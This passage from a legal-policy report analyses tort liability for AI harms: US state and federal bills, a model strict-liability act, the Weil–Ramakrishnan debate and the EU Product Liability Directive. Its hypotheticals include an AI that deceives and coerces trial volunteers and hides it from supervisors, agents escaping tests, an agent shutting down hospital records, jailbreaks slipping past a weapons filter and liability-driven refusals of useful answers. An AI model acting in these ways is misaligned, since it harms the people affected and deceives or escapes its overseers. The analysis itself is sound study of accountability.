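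The audit reports could still be important evidence in court, since a developer would struggle to explain one that found a serious departure from its framework a few months before a disaster. SB 315 requires the company to keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, but such exemptions do not normally prevent a plaintiff from demanding the company's own documents in a lawsuit. This legal risk may lead developers to write vaguer frameworks, because a specific promise is easier to break and the breach is easier to prove.

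SB 3444 would have made compliance a complete defence to negligence under Illinois law, but the defence might not have applied to victims in other states. If a developer in California had injured people in Texas, a court would have had to decide which state's law governed, and it might well not have chosen Illinois law.

### The RISE Act

In June 2025, U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed a narrower federal immunity in the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. It would protect a developer from civil liability for its model's errors when a professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses the model to serve a client. The developer would have to publish documents describing the model's design and performance, warn professionals about its known limitations, and keep this information up to date. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

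The RISE Act is based on the idea that professionals are trained to check their tools and already owe their clients a duty of care. If a hospital's doctors relied on a model that miscalculated a drug dose, the injured patients could sue the doctors but generally not the developer. That is reasonable for a single error that a competent doctor should have caught, but less so for a subtle flaw that injures 150 patients in 40 hospitals, because no individual doctor would see the pattern and only the developer could correct the model everywhere. The RISE Act would not protect developers from claims over the two mass shootings, because criminals who misuse a model are not serving clients.

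Congress has not passed the RISE Act, and the bill will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Federal attempts to override state law

A valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which can include tort law made by judges. Lawyers call this pre-emption. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal statute on medical devices blocked a patient's negligence claim over an FDA-approved heart catheter. The statute barred additional state "requirements", and the Court counted a duty enforced through damages as one of them. A federal AI law with similar wording could therefore remove victims' claims without mentioning lawsuits.

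Federal attempts to override state law have so far targeted AI statutes more than ordinary negligence law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI statutes from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the FTC voted in July 2026 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the President nor the FTC has that power. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and a policy statement lacks the force of a statute, but the administration can put pressure on states in other ways. In February the White House told a leader of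 Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill on frontier models, which later died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The White House came closer to addressing liability in March 2026, when it sent Congress a framework for a national AI law. The framework recommended barring states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. Fines would clearly count as penalties, but it is less clear whether damages would. If Congress adopted the recommendation and courts read it to cover damages, it could defeat claims like those over the Florida State shooting.

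The main bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, avoids this problem. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered an early version. The bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which could block much of SB 315. But it also preserves generally applicable law, which should include negligence. A developer might still argue that a verdict faulting it for skipping an outside audit amounts to a new state obligation to hire auditors.

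Trahan has since proposed making the federal rules a minimum. Her outline of 19 November would keep state laws that protect people more than the bill does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of November.

Senate negotiators have discussed a stronger law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The draft would leave victims worse off than they are now if they could not sue for a breach of the federal duty and the override also blocked ordinary negligence claims.

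There was still no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, argued at the event Keith covered that companies need consistent rules across all 50 states. Doug Fiefia, the Republican legislator behind the Utah bill, objected to freezing state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI". Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues expect them to take up AI but consider it unclear what form their effort will take (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

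## The AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act and the dispute over strict liability

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would have shielded developers from negligence claims after the largest disasters. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, proposed the opposite in a model bill for states, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill, which has no force until a legislature passes it, would make frontier developers pay for a catastrophe however careful they had been. It puts into statutory language one side of a long academic argument, in which Gabriel Weil supports strict liability for frontier developers and Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence.

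### What the bill counts as a catastrophe

Strict liability would apply once a frontier model had caused at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. A death toll of at least 100 would therefore help victims' legal claims, whereas under SB 3444 it would hurt them.

The bill adds up all the deaths that a single developer's models cause within any twelve months, even if they come from separate events. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and 120 of them die in a year in separate incidents after following bad medical advice. Together, the deaths would count as a catastrophe under the bill, so every family could sue without proving carelessness. A competitor's chatbot that is just as dangerous but has 50 million users would cause about 12 deaths, and those families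 would have to rely on ordinary law. The threshold thus depends on a developer's size as well as on how dangerous its models are. Each case would also be harder to prove, because a family would have to show that the developer's models had caused at least 99 other deaths, and the bill does not require anyone to keep count.

The bill might also reach smaller harms. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes frontier development as ultra-hazardous only when a model causes catastrophic harm, but the bill's declaration has no such limit. It makes the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity under the state's common law, which applies strict liability to small injuries as well as large ones. The family of a single victim could argue that the declaration covers them too.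 A judge would probably reject that argument based on the bill's title and stated purpose, but the drafters could have ruled it out by adding a few words.

### Who would pay

Liability under the bill is joint and several, so victims can collect all their damages from any one liable company. It covers every frontier developer in the "chain of development", including those that trained the original model, substantially improved it or published its weights. A developer that pays more than its share can recover the difference from the others, in proportion to how much each contributed to the harm. A passive investor is not liable, but a parent company is if it has day-to-day authority over how its subsidiary develops or releases models. Union Carbide would presumably have argued that it had no such authority over the plant at Bhopal.

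The Act would bar a developer from arguing in its defense that its model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. California already bars the argument about autonomy. Strict liability applies regardless of how careful a developer was, so the clause matters mainly for causation. It should stop a developer from arguing that its own agent's decision was a superseding cause.

A developer that publishes a model's weights is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model, or of models derived from it, for five years after release. It is unclear how this fits with the general rule, which has no time limit and does not mention foreseeability. The special rule adds little if both apply, but if it replaces the general rule, publishing the weights could leave a developer with less liability than keeping the model on its own servers.

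Deployers, distributors, cloud companies, universities and ordinary users owe nothing under the bill unless they belong to the same corporate group as a developer in the chain. They remain liable under other laws, and victims keep their existing claims for negligence and defective products. The bill also overrides contracts that force victims into private arbitration or limit what they can recover.

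Another clause is meant to stop developers from shifting the cost to their business customers. It voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer, or cover what the developer owes under the bill. Read literally, this includes insurance policies. Courts would probably not read it that way, since the criticism in the bill's findings is limited to contracts with downstream companies. But many state laws against indemnities in construction contracts expressly exempt insurance, and this bill should too.

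The omission is awkward because the bill does not otherwise provide for losses that a developer cannot pay. It has no liability cap, but it also lacks the compulsory insurance and pooled payments used in the nuclear scheme. If a developer with $5 billion in assets caused $200 billion of damage, its victims would be entitled to the full amount but could collect at most 2.5% of it.

### Whether a criminal's misuse counts

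The bill covers harm "caused by" a model but does not specify whether that includes harm from a crime committed with the model's help. The Future of Life Institute's summary cites help with developing a bioweapon as an example of the danger, so the drafters evidently meant to include misuse. The rule on published weights also supports this reading, because it covers harm from "any deployment", and misuse is one of the main dangers of publishing weights.

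A defendant would have good arguments against strict liability for a terrorist attack carried out with its model. The bill leaves the defence of superseding cause in place. It also relies on the common law of abnormally dangerous activities, and the Restatement left open whether strict liability under that law still applies when the harm results from an intentional crime. One of the bill's findings attributes every catastrophe that a model causes to decisions by the people who designed, trained and released it, which describes a malfunction better than a terrorist attack.

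A judge who consulted the summary would probably interpret the Act as covering misuse, but one who read only the text might not. Adding a sentence that says a third party's crime does not relieve the developer of liability would settle the matter. Victims would still have to prove that the model made a difference to the attack.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, draws on the economics of pollution to argue that developers profit from frontier models while other people bear much of the risk, so the law should make developers pay for it. Governments can tax carbon dioxide because they can estimate the damage each tonne does, although nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular tonne. With AI, the danger of a single decision is hard to measure in advance, but victims can often trace a disaster to a particular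 model. Weil therefore prefers holding developers liable after harm occurs to taxing them in advance.

He also thinks strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because they don't have to decide what reasonable care requires in a field that few judges understand. It also gives developers a reason to invent better precautions. Under negligence, a developer that already follows established safety practices gains little legal protection by discovering a new one, but under strict liability it saves money whenever the new practice prevents an injury it would have had to pay for.

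In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, both of which carry strict liability. The comparison works well for an agent that escapes from its developer, as a tiger might escape from its owner, but less well for a criminal's use of a model that is doing what its developer intended.

### Punitive damages for near misses

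Strict liability cannot make a company pay more than it has, so Weil proposes making it pay earlier, when a smaller failure shows that it risked much greater harm. The AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes such failures as "nearly catastrophic".

Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a dangerous drug. When it cannot find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 of them, at a cost of $100,000 each, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Weil would divide the $2 billion among the plaintiffs as punitive damages, giving each an extra $20 million.

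American courts do not currently award punitive damages in this way. They usually require malice or recklessness, which Weil would drop, and the Constitution limits the amounts. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages would be valid. For $10 million in compensatory damages, a ninefold award would be $90 million, less than 5% of what Weil proposes.

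The Court has sometimes allowed a much higher ratio when the plaintiff narrowly escaped a larger loss. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993) it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it ruled that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts, and that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people outside the case. Nearly all of Weil's $2 billion represents danger to people outside the case. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could make the reform, but neither can override the Constitution. A civil penalty paid to the state might be easier to defend, because the state can sue on behalf of everyone the system endangered.

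The jury would also have to estimate the 0.2%. If the true figure were 0.02%, the right award would be $200 million. Weil replies that every AI safety policy depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury would be better placed than a regulator because it would already know how the system had failed. The jury would know that, but it could infer little from a single failure about how often a similar system would kill millions.

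Weil acknowledges that the method fails if catastrophes tend to come without warning. Awards would also be too low if most near misses never reached a court. If only one in ten did, the court would have to award $20 billion for a developer to face an expected cost of $2 billion, and many developers could not pay that. Companies might also learn to prevent the small failures that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely.

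### The benefits that developers do not capture

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes developers pay for all the harm their models cause, although they receive only part of the benefit. Vaccine makers left the market for a similar reason. With AI, he expects the main effect to be on which requests models will answer. If one answer in ten million about drug doses leads to a death, and the developer must pay $10 million for each death, then each answer carries an expected liability of $1, probably much more than the developer earns from it. The developer would be better off making its model refuse such questions, even if the answers prevented far more deaths than they caused.

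Weil replies that governments should pay for the benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of letting developers impose risks on other people. He also expects developers to find many precautions that reduce the danger without losing much of the benefit. Ramakrishnan answers that a general grant would not change the model's behaviour, because the developer would keep the grant whether or not its model answered the question. He argues that only a payment tied to particular answers would help, and doubts any government could run such a scheme.

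This is a good argument against strict liability for everyday advice, which the model bill could cover by adding up deaths over a year. It is weaker for the most dangerous abilities, since few people would lose anything if a public chatbot refused to help design a pathogen. Hacking is a harder case, because the skills an attacker uses to break into a hospital's computers also help the hospital find its weak points first. For this reason, Ramakrishnan thinks it may sometimes be right to publish a model with such skills. He also doubts that courts could draw a clear line between an ability to attack a power grid, which might be abnormally dangerous, and an ability to find flaws in ordinary code. The model bill does not require courts to draw that line, because its test is whether a model was capable of causing a catastrophe, and any model that has caused one meets it.

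### Sellers of dangerous goods

Without a new statute, judges could impose strict liability only by departing from the precedents that shield sellers of dangerous goods from it. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a case against a gun maker that Ramakrishnan cites, Oregon's Supreme Court required the danger to come from the activity itself, not from someone else's improper use. A comment in the Restatement (Third) likewise attributes the danger of guns to their misuse, not their sale.

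This precedent protects a developer best when a customer misuses its model. It offers less protection when a developer tests a hacking agent on its own computers, because the developer itself is then using the dangerous thing. Ramakrishnan accepts that legislatures can override the precedents. The model bill would do so by declaring the development and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous.

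### Inferring fault from a malfunction

Supporters of strict liability argue that victims cannot prove negligence when the developer holds the evidence. Ramakrishnan proposes a change within negligence law to help victims. If a model clearly malfunctioned, a jury could infer that its developer had been careless, without expert evidence or other proof of a mistake. Courts already allow similar inferences under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") when an accident would not normally happen without negligence. A stronger version of the proposal would require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

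He distinguishes malfunctions from answers that merely turn out badly. A medical chatbot malfunctions if it invents an obvious falsehood, but not if it suggests a plausible diagnosis that proves wrong. A model that encourages a suicidal user to die has malfunctioned. A model probably has not malfunctioned if it gives information to a lawyer who says he is researching AI liability and who then uses that information to kill himself.

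The proposal would help victims most after a disaster that an AI agent caused on its own, since Ramakrishnan counts behaviour that resembles a serious crime as a malfunction. It would also apply when a model escaped from a test, which product liability probably would not cover. It would do less for the victims of a terrorist who claimed to be a vaccine researcher, because a model that answers someone who convincingly poses as a researcher is working as intended.

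One objection to strict liability is that if plaintiffs could win without investigating a developer, they might expose less about how the developer works. Ramakrishnan takes this objection seriously, but he thinks it unfair to make victims with good claims spend more on their cases so that the public can learn more. He also expects plaintiffs to keep looking for evidence of misconduct because such evidence can increase their damages.

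### Whether releasing a model can be careless in itself

Economists often favour strict liability because it affects how much of an activity people do, as well as how carefully they do it. Suppose a truck driver takes a longer route to a shop because it is prettier. He drives carefully, but the extra distance puts more pedestrians at risk. Few courts would call his choice of route negligent. If he had to pay for every accident he caused, even when he was careful, he would take the longer route only when the view was worth the added risk.

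Weil applies this reasoning to AI in a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes. He argues that negligence law examines a developer's precautions but not its decision to build a dangerous model at all. If a model causes harm through behaviour that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent, a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken.

Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He expects juries to be unsympathetic to a developer that releases a model it cannot control and then argues that nobody could have controlled it. In the cases he has examined, every developer has instead claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

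Ramakrishnan is probably right about reckless releases, but Weil's argument still applies to releases that were worth the risk. Suppose a model brings benefits of $1 billion and has a 0.1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, an expected cost of $200 million. If no further precaution is worth its cost, releasing the model is reasonable, and a developer that meets the negligence standard owes nothing if the disaster happens. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for as much of the damage as it could. The dispute is then over whether the victims or the developer should bear the losses from a reasonable release.

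### The incentive not to look for risks

Under either rule, liability can discourage developers from investigating their models. Strict liability removes part of the problem, because a developer that must pay anyway has less to fear from a document showing it knew of a danger. Ramakrishnan considers this a partial solution at best, since such documents can still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for suffering.

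He also thinks strict liability could make matters worse by encouraging developers to publish their models' weights. When the victim no longer has to prove fault, the developer's best remaining defence is that its model did not cause the harm, so evidence of what the model can do becomes more damaging to the developer. A developer that publishes the weights has no logs of what an attacker asked. Under negligence, a jury could hold this riskier form of release against the developer, but under strict liability the choice makes no difference once the plaintiff has proved causation.

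Weil's proposed punitive damages might create a similar problem. Plaintiffs would need evidence of how likely a catastrophe had been, and the best evidence would often be the developer's own tests, even though the damages would not depend on whether the developer knew of the danger.

### Which rule works better when a company cannot pay

The earlier example of a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible $200 billion catastrophe comes from Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence. The table shows the cost of each programme plus the remaining expected loss. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing if it adopts at least the programme that courts require.

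| Programme (cost; remaining risk) | Total expected cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost under negligence, if courts require the advanced programme | Developer's cost under negligence, if courts require the comprehensive programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic ($10 million; 1%) | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced ($50 million; 0.5%) | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
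| Comprehensive ($200 million; 0.1%) | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic programme, the worst of the three for society. Negligence works better if courts require the advanced programme. The developer then spends $50 million on it and avoids a 1% chance of losing everything. The net saving is only $10 million, so this result depends on the courts being fairly reliable. If the chance of a jury wrongly finding the developer careless after a catastrophe were more than 40%, the basic programme would again be cheaper for the developer.

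Ramakrishnan writes that negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but his figures do not support this. The basic programme can never cost the developer more than $60 million, even if every court found it negligent, so the developer has no financial reason to spend $200 million. If courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would ignore them and go back to the basic one, so a less demanding standard would lead to more safety.

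Although negligence leads to better prevention here, the victims would receive nothing if the catastrophe happened despite the advanced programme, because the developer would have met its duty. Under strict liability, they could at least share the developer's $5 billion.

Negligence loses its advantage over strict liability when the developer is richer. Under strict liability, a developer with more than $37.5 billion to lose would choose the comprehensive programme, because the reduction in risk would be worth more to it than the extra $150 million that programme costs compared with the advanced one. Google's parent company has far more than that to lose. But Ramakrishnan also considers catastrophes that cost trillions of dollars, which would bankrupt almost any company.

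### What the figures imply for regulation and insurance

Neither liability rule makes the $5 billion developer adopt the comprehensive programme, which is the best one. A regulator could forbid the release of any model without it. A fine that was certain to be imposed would also work, but under strict liability it would have to exceed $145 million, because the comprehensive programme costs the developer that much more than the basic one. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

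Compulsory insurance could have the same effect if the insurer could see which programme the developer used and charged accordingly. The policy would not have to cover the whole $200 billion, because under strict liability the savings on premiums would make the comprehensive programme the cheapest choice once cover exceeded $37.5 billion. That amount is still more than 100 times the $300 million of cover that OpenAI had reportedly obtained by October 2025. Ramakrishnan would rely on regulation here, while Weil prefers insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous abilities. Under Weil's approach, a developer that could neither buy a policy nor raise enough capital to cover the risk itself could not deploy the model, which he admits is partly regulation.

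Weil's proposed punitive damages could also change the developer's choice if near misses are common enough. Suppose near misses are ten times as likely as catastrophes under each programme, and a court orders the developer to pay $4 billion after a near miss. The developer's expected cost rises to $460 million with the basic programme, $275 million with the advanced one and $245 million with the comprehensive one, which is now the cheapest. If near misses were only as common as catastrophes, the advanced programme would be the cheapest, at $95 million, and the developer would still not choose the comprehensive one. The proposal therefore depends heavily on how many near misses precede a catastrophe, which nobody knows for AI.

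### Deployers and companies that modify a model

Weil and Ramakrishnan write mainly about developers, but a disaster may also involve a company that altered the model or used it badly. Suppose a water company retrains a developer's model to run its treatment works and carelessly removes a safeguard. The model adds too much of a chemical to the water, and 120 people die. Damages are $600 million, but the water company can pay only $100 million.

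Under negligence, the developer probably owes nothing if it was careful and had no reason to expect carelessness from the water company. The victims then receive $100 million. If the developer was also careless, for example because it gave misleading instructions for retraining, a jury might assign it 30% of the fault. In states where each defendant owes only its own share, the developer would pay $180 million and the victims would receive $280 million. In states that keep joint and several liability, the victims could collect the other $500 million from the developer and receive the full $600 million.

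Under the model bill, the developer would owe the whole $600 million whether or not it had been careful, as long as its model was a proximate cause of the deaths. The water company would owe nothing under the bill, although the victims could still sue it for negligence. Trout's proposal would protect the water company from negligence suits too. The developer might have trouble recovering anything from the water company, because the bill provides for contribution only between frontier developers and voids indemnities from anyone else. It could seek contribution under the state's general law, which the bill does not clearly exclude. If that failed, and the victims sued only the developer because it had more money, the company that removed the safeguard might pay nothing.

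Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a bill based on product liability, in September 2025. According to Humanoid Liability, a website that follows legislation on robots and AI, developers would be liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings, broken promises about performance and unreasonably dangerous systems. They could not use their terms of service to escape liability, and the Attorney General could sue both developers and deployers. As introduced, the bill would also treat a deployer as a developer if it substantially modified or intentionally misused a system. The water company would then probably bear the main responsibility, and the victims could recover from the original developer only by proving that its own product was defective.

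| | Negligence | Model bill | AI LEAD Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm required | Any physical injury | 100 deaths or another catastrophic threshold | No catastrophic threshold |
| Original developer | Liable if careless | Liable without fault | Liable for a defective product or broken warranty |
| Deployer that leaves the model unchanged | Liable if careless | Exempt, but other claims remain | Liable in some cases, such as intentional misuse |
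| Company that modifies the model | Liable if careless | Exempt unless it is a frontier developer | Liable as a developer if the change is substantial |

The Future of Life Institute has also written a product liability bill. Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would classify frontier models as products and allow joint and several liability across the whole AI value chain, not just for frontier developers. LawAI has likewise recommended that Congress establish joint and several liability for harms involving AI and consider limits on indemnities that favour powerful developers. Joint liability would give victims more companies to collect from, but a small deployer could then owe full damages for harm caused by a flaw that only the developer could have found.

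## The European Union's Product Liability Directive

American bills that would treat AI as a product are still proposals, but the European Union has already passed such a law. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for deaths and injuries caused by defective products, even if the manufacturers were careful. It sets no minimum number of casualties, so the same rules apply whether a defect harms one person or a thousand.

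### The start date and the national laws

Each member state must have national laws that achieve the directive's aims by 9 December 2026. The new rules cover products that enter the EU market from that day. The original text covered only products that entered the market after 9 December, and the 1985 directive it replaces continued to cover those from before that date, so neither covered a product launched on the day itself. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed this gap in May 2026.

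At least four of the 27 member states had transposed the directive into national law by early December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, lists Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia as having done so. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill in November, but it would not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, though Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that its government still expected to meet the deadline. France and Spain had reported no significant progress a month earlier, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026).

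Under EU law, a victim normally cannot rely on a directive itself against a private company. If a member state misses the deadline for writing the directive into national law, its judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows, and a victim who loses out may be able to claim compensation from the state. In cross-border cases, the law of the victim's home country usually applies if the product was on sale there. A faulty model could therefore injure people in Germany and France and leave the German victims with clearer rights if Germany had adopted the rules and France had not.

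Models released before the new directive's start date stay under the 1985 rules, and lawyers long disputed whether those rules cover software. DLA Piper's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that both regimes will apply for about ten years. The overlap may be shorter for AI because developers replace their models often. A substantial modification, including one made by an update or by the system's own learning, also creates a new product, so an older model can come under the new rules.

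### Software and information

The directive covers software whether it runs on the customer's device or on the developer's servers. A developer therefore can't argue, as OpenAI does in California, that its chatbot is a service and not a product.

The directive's recitals, which guide judges but do not bind them, exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book, from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the same idea to an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. No court has yet decided whether the exclusion covers a chatbot's dangerous answer. A developer could argue that the answer is information. The victims would reply that their complaint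 is about the software that composed the answer and the filter that failed to stop it. Their argument seems stronger, because a law that expressly covers AI systems would achieve little if everything a chatbot wrote fell outside it.

### How a court judges whether a model is defective

Suppose the attack in the earlier example, in which a chatbot on a company's website helps a man kill 120 people, takes place in Germany in 2027, and the developer released the model that year. The families must prove that they suffered damage, that the product was defective, and that the defect caused the damage. They do not have to prove that anyone was careless.

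A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it, including some misuse. The recitals give mild examples of misuse, such as a machine operator's loss of concentration or the behaviour of children. They also describe foreseeable use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which excludes murder. The developer would argue that the public expects a chatbot to be safe for ordinary users, but not to stop every criminal from misusing it.

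The families' best answer is probably that the model was insecure. A product can be defective because of a weakness in its cybersecurity, and a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards resembles such a weakness. The families could also cite the developer's publicity. If the developer had told the public that its model refused to help with chemical weapons, people were entitled to expect the filter to work. A warning in the small print that the filter might fail would not be enough, because a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by listing its dangers.

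The directive is stricter about products that go wrong by themselves. Judges must consider a product's ability to learn after its release, and according to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If a hospital bought an AI agent and the agent shut down the hospital's drug records, the developer would have trouble avoiding liability by arguing that nobody had predicted it.

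But the directive probably would not cover escapes like those of 2026. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means using it commercially in the EU for the first time, so a test in California would not count, even if the agents injured patients in France. A developer would also have a defence if someone stole an unreleased model.

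The date for judging whether a product was defective depends on when it left the manufacturer's control. A developer keeps control of a model on its own servers, so a court could judge the model by what the public was entitled to expect on the day of the attack. The date for published weights is less certain, because the developer can offer a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. In either case, the later release of a safer model does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

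### Evidence and presumptions

Once the families have made a plausible case, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, such as chat logs and safety tests. The order must be necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require the developer to compile new documents or explain technical material in plain terms. This power is narrower than the American disclosure that India wanted for the Bhopal victims, but Reed Smith expects a significant change in countries where courts have traditionally ordered little disclosure.

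Germany has gone further than the directive requires. A&O Shearman explains that German judges can also order disclosure from third parties, including suppliers and the authorities that monitor product safety, though third parties may refuse to reveal their own trade secrets. An independent expert can examine source code or training data, and only the other side's lawyers see the results.

The European Union's directive also lets victims win without complete proof. In certain situations, the court presumes in the victim's favor, and the defendant can try to rebut the presumption.

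| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant did not disclose evidence as required | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary circumstances or foreseeable use, and this caused the damage | Defect |
| The victim has established a defect, and the damage is typical of it | Causation |
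| Proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

The presumption about malfunctions resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal for American negligence law. It would help the hospital's patients more than the families of the 120, because a model that a criminal has tricked has not obviously malfunctioned.

The presumption for difficult cases is the one most clearly written with AI in mind. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of complexity, and a victim need not explain how an AI system works to show that proof is difficult. But the victim still has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. If "likely" means more likely than not, a victim could not meet this standard for the model in the earlier example, which made the difference in only four of every 14 successful attacks. The lower standard would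 help victims more in countries whose courts usually require near certainty.

Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their versions, according to Eversheds Sutherland, so the presumption would be easier to obtain there. Reed Smith doubts that they are allowed to, because the directive generally forbids states to give victims more or less protection than it provides.

### Who is liable

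Several companies may owe the 120 families compensation. The manufacturer of the finished chatbot is liable, and a company counts as a manufacturer if it puts its own name or trademark on a product. The company that ran the website could therefore be liable if it presented the chatbot as its own, even if it wrote none of the software.

The developer is liable as the maker of a component if its model was defective and made the chatbot defective. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the chatbot's design or its manufacturer's instructions, for example if the website company ordered a version without the usual filter.

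If the developer is outside the EU, the families can also claim from the product's importer and from the developer's authorised representative. This is a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to act for the developer. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, requires many foreign developers to appoint one. A representative may have few assets, so Germany's parliament has asked the government to consider making representatives carry insurance. Distributors are liable only if they are asked to identify a responsible company in the EU or their own supplier and fail to do so within a month.

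Liability is joint and several, and a company that pays the families can try to recover a share from the others under national law.

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into use, is also treated as a manufacturer. Where no specific safety rule defines a substantial modification, a change qualifies if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also increases or changes the danger. The water company in the earlier example, which retrained a model and removed a safeguard, would probably meet this test. It would face liability in any case, because the directive counts water as a product and the water it supplied was poisonous.

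The original developer could argue that its model was safe when it left the developer's control. It would lose that defence if it had authorised or consented to the modification. A developer that sells retraining as a service on its own servers would have trouble denying consent. One that only publishes weights has a better argument that it did not consent, though a licence that expressly allows changes might weaken that argument.

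### When a criminal uses a defective model

Under Article 13, a manufacturer cannot reduce or avoid its liability on the ground that a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. In the Oklahoma City case, by contrast, American judges treated the bombers' crime as a superseding cause.

The rule also affects how much a developer pays. In the earlier Californian example, OpenAI owed $3.6 million of a $10 million award. Under the directive, a developer whose defective model had contributed to the same death would owe all the damages. It could try to recover part of them from the attacker, but attackers would seldom have the money.

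Article 13 applies only if a defect was one of the causes, and a model is not defective merely because it helped an attacker. Suppose a developer's tests show that a small change of wording gets past its filter for chemical weapons, but it releases the model anyway, and an attacker uses the same trick. If the court finds that the filter was weaker than the public was entitled to expect, the developer can't avoid liability by blaming the attacker. If the attacker had asked only chemistry questions that any textbook answers, the victims' families would probably fail to show a defect.

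The developer could also argue that the attacker would have found the same help elsewhere. The families might then rely on the presumption of causation, because poisoning is the kind of damage that a weak filter for chemical weapons typically allows. The developer could try to rebut the presumption with evidence of the attacker's training and his other sources. The directive also does not replace national courts' own tests for whether a cause is too remote.

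### Limits on claims

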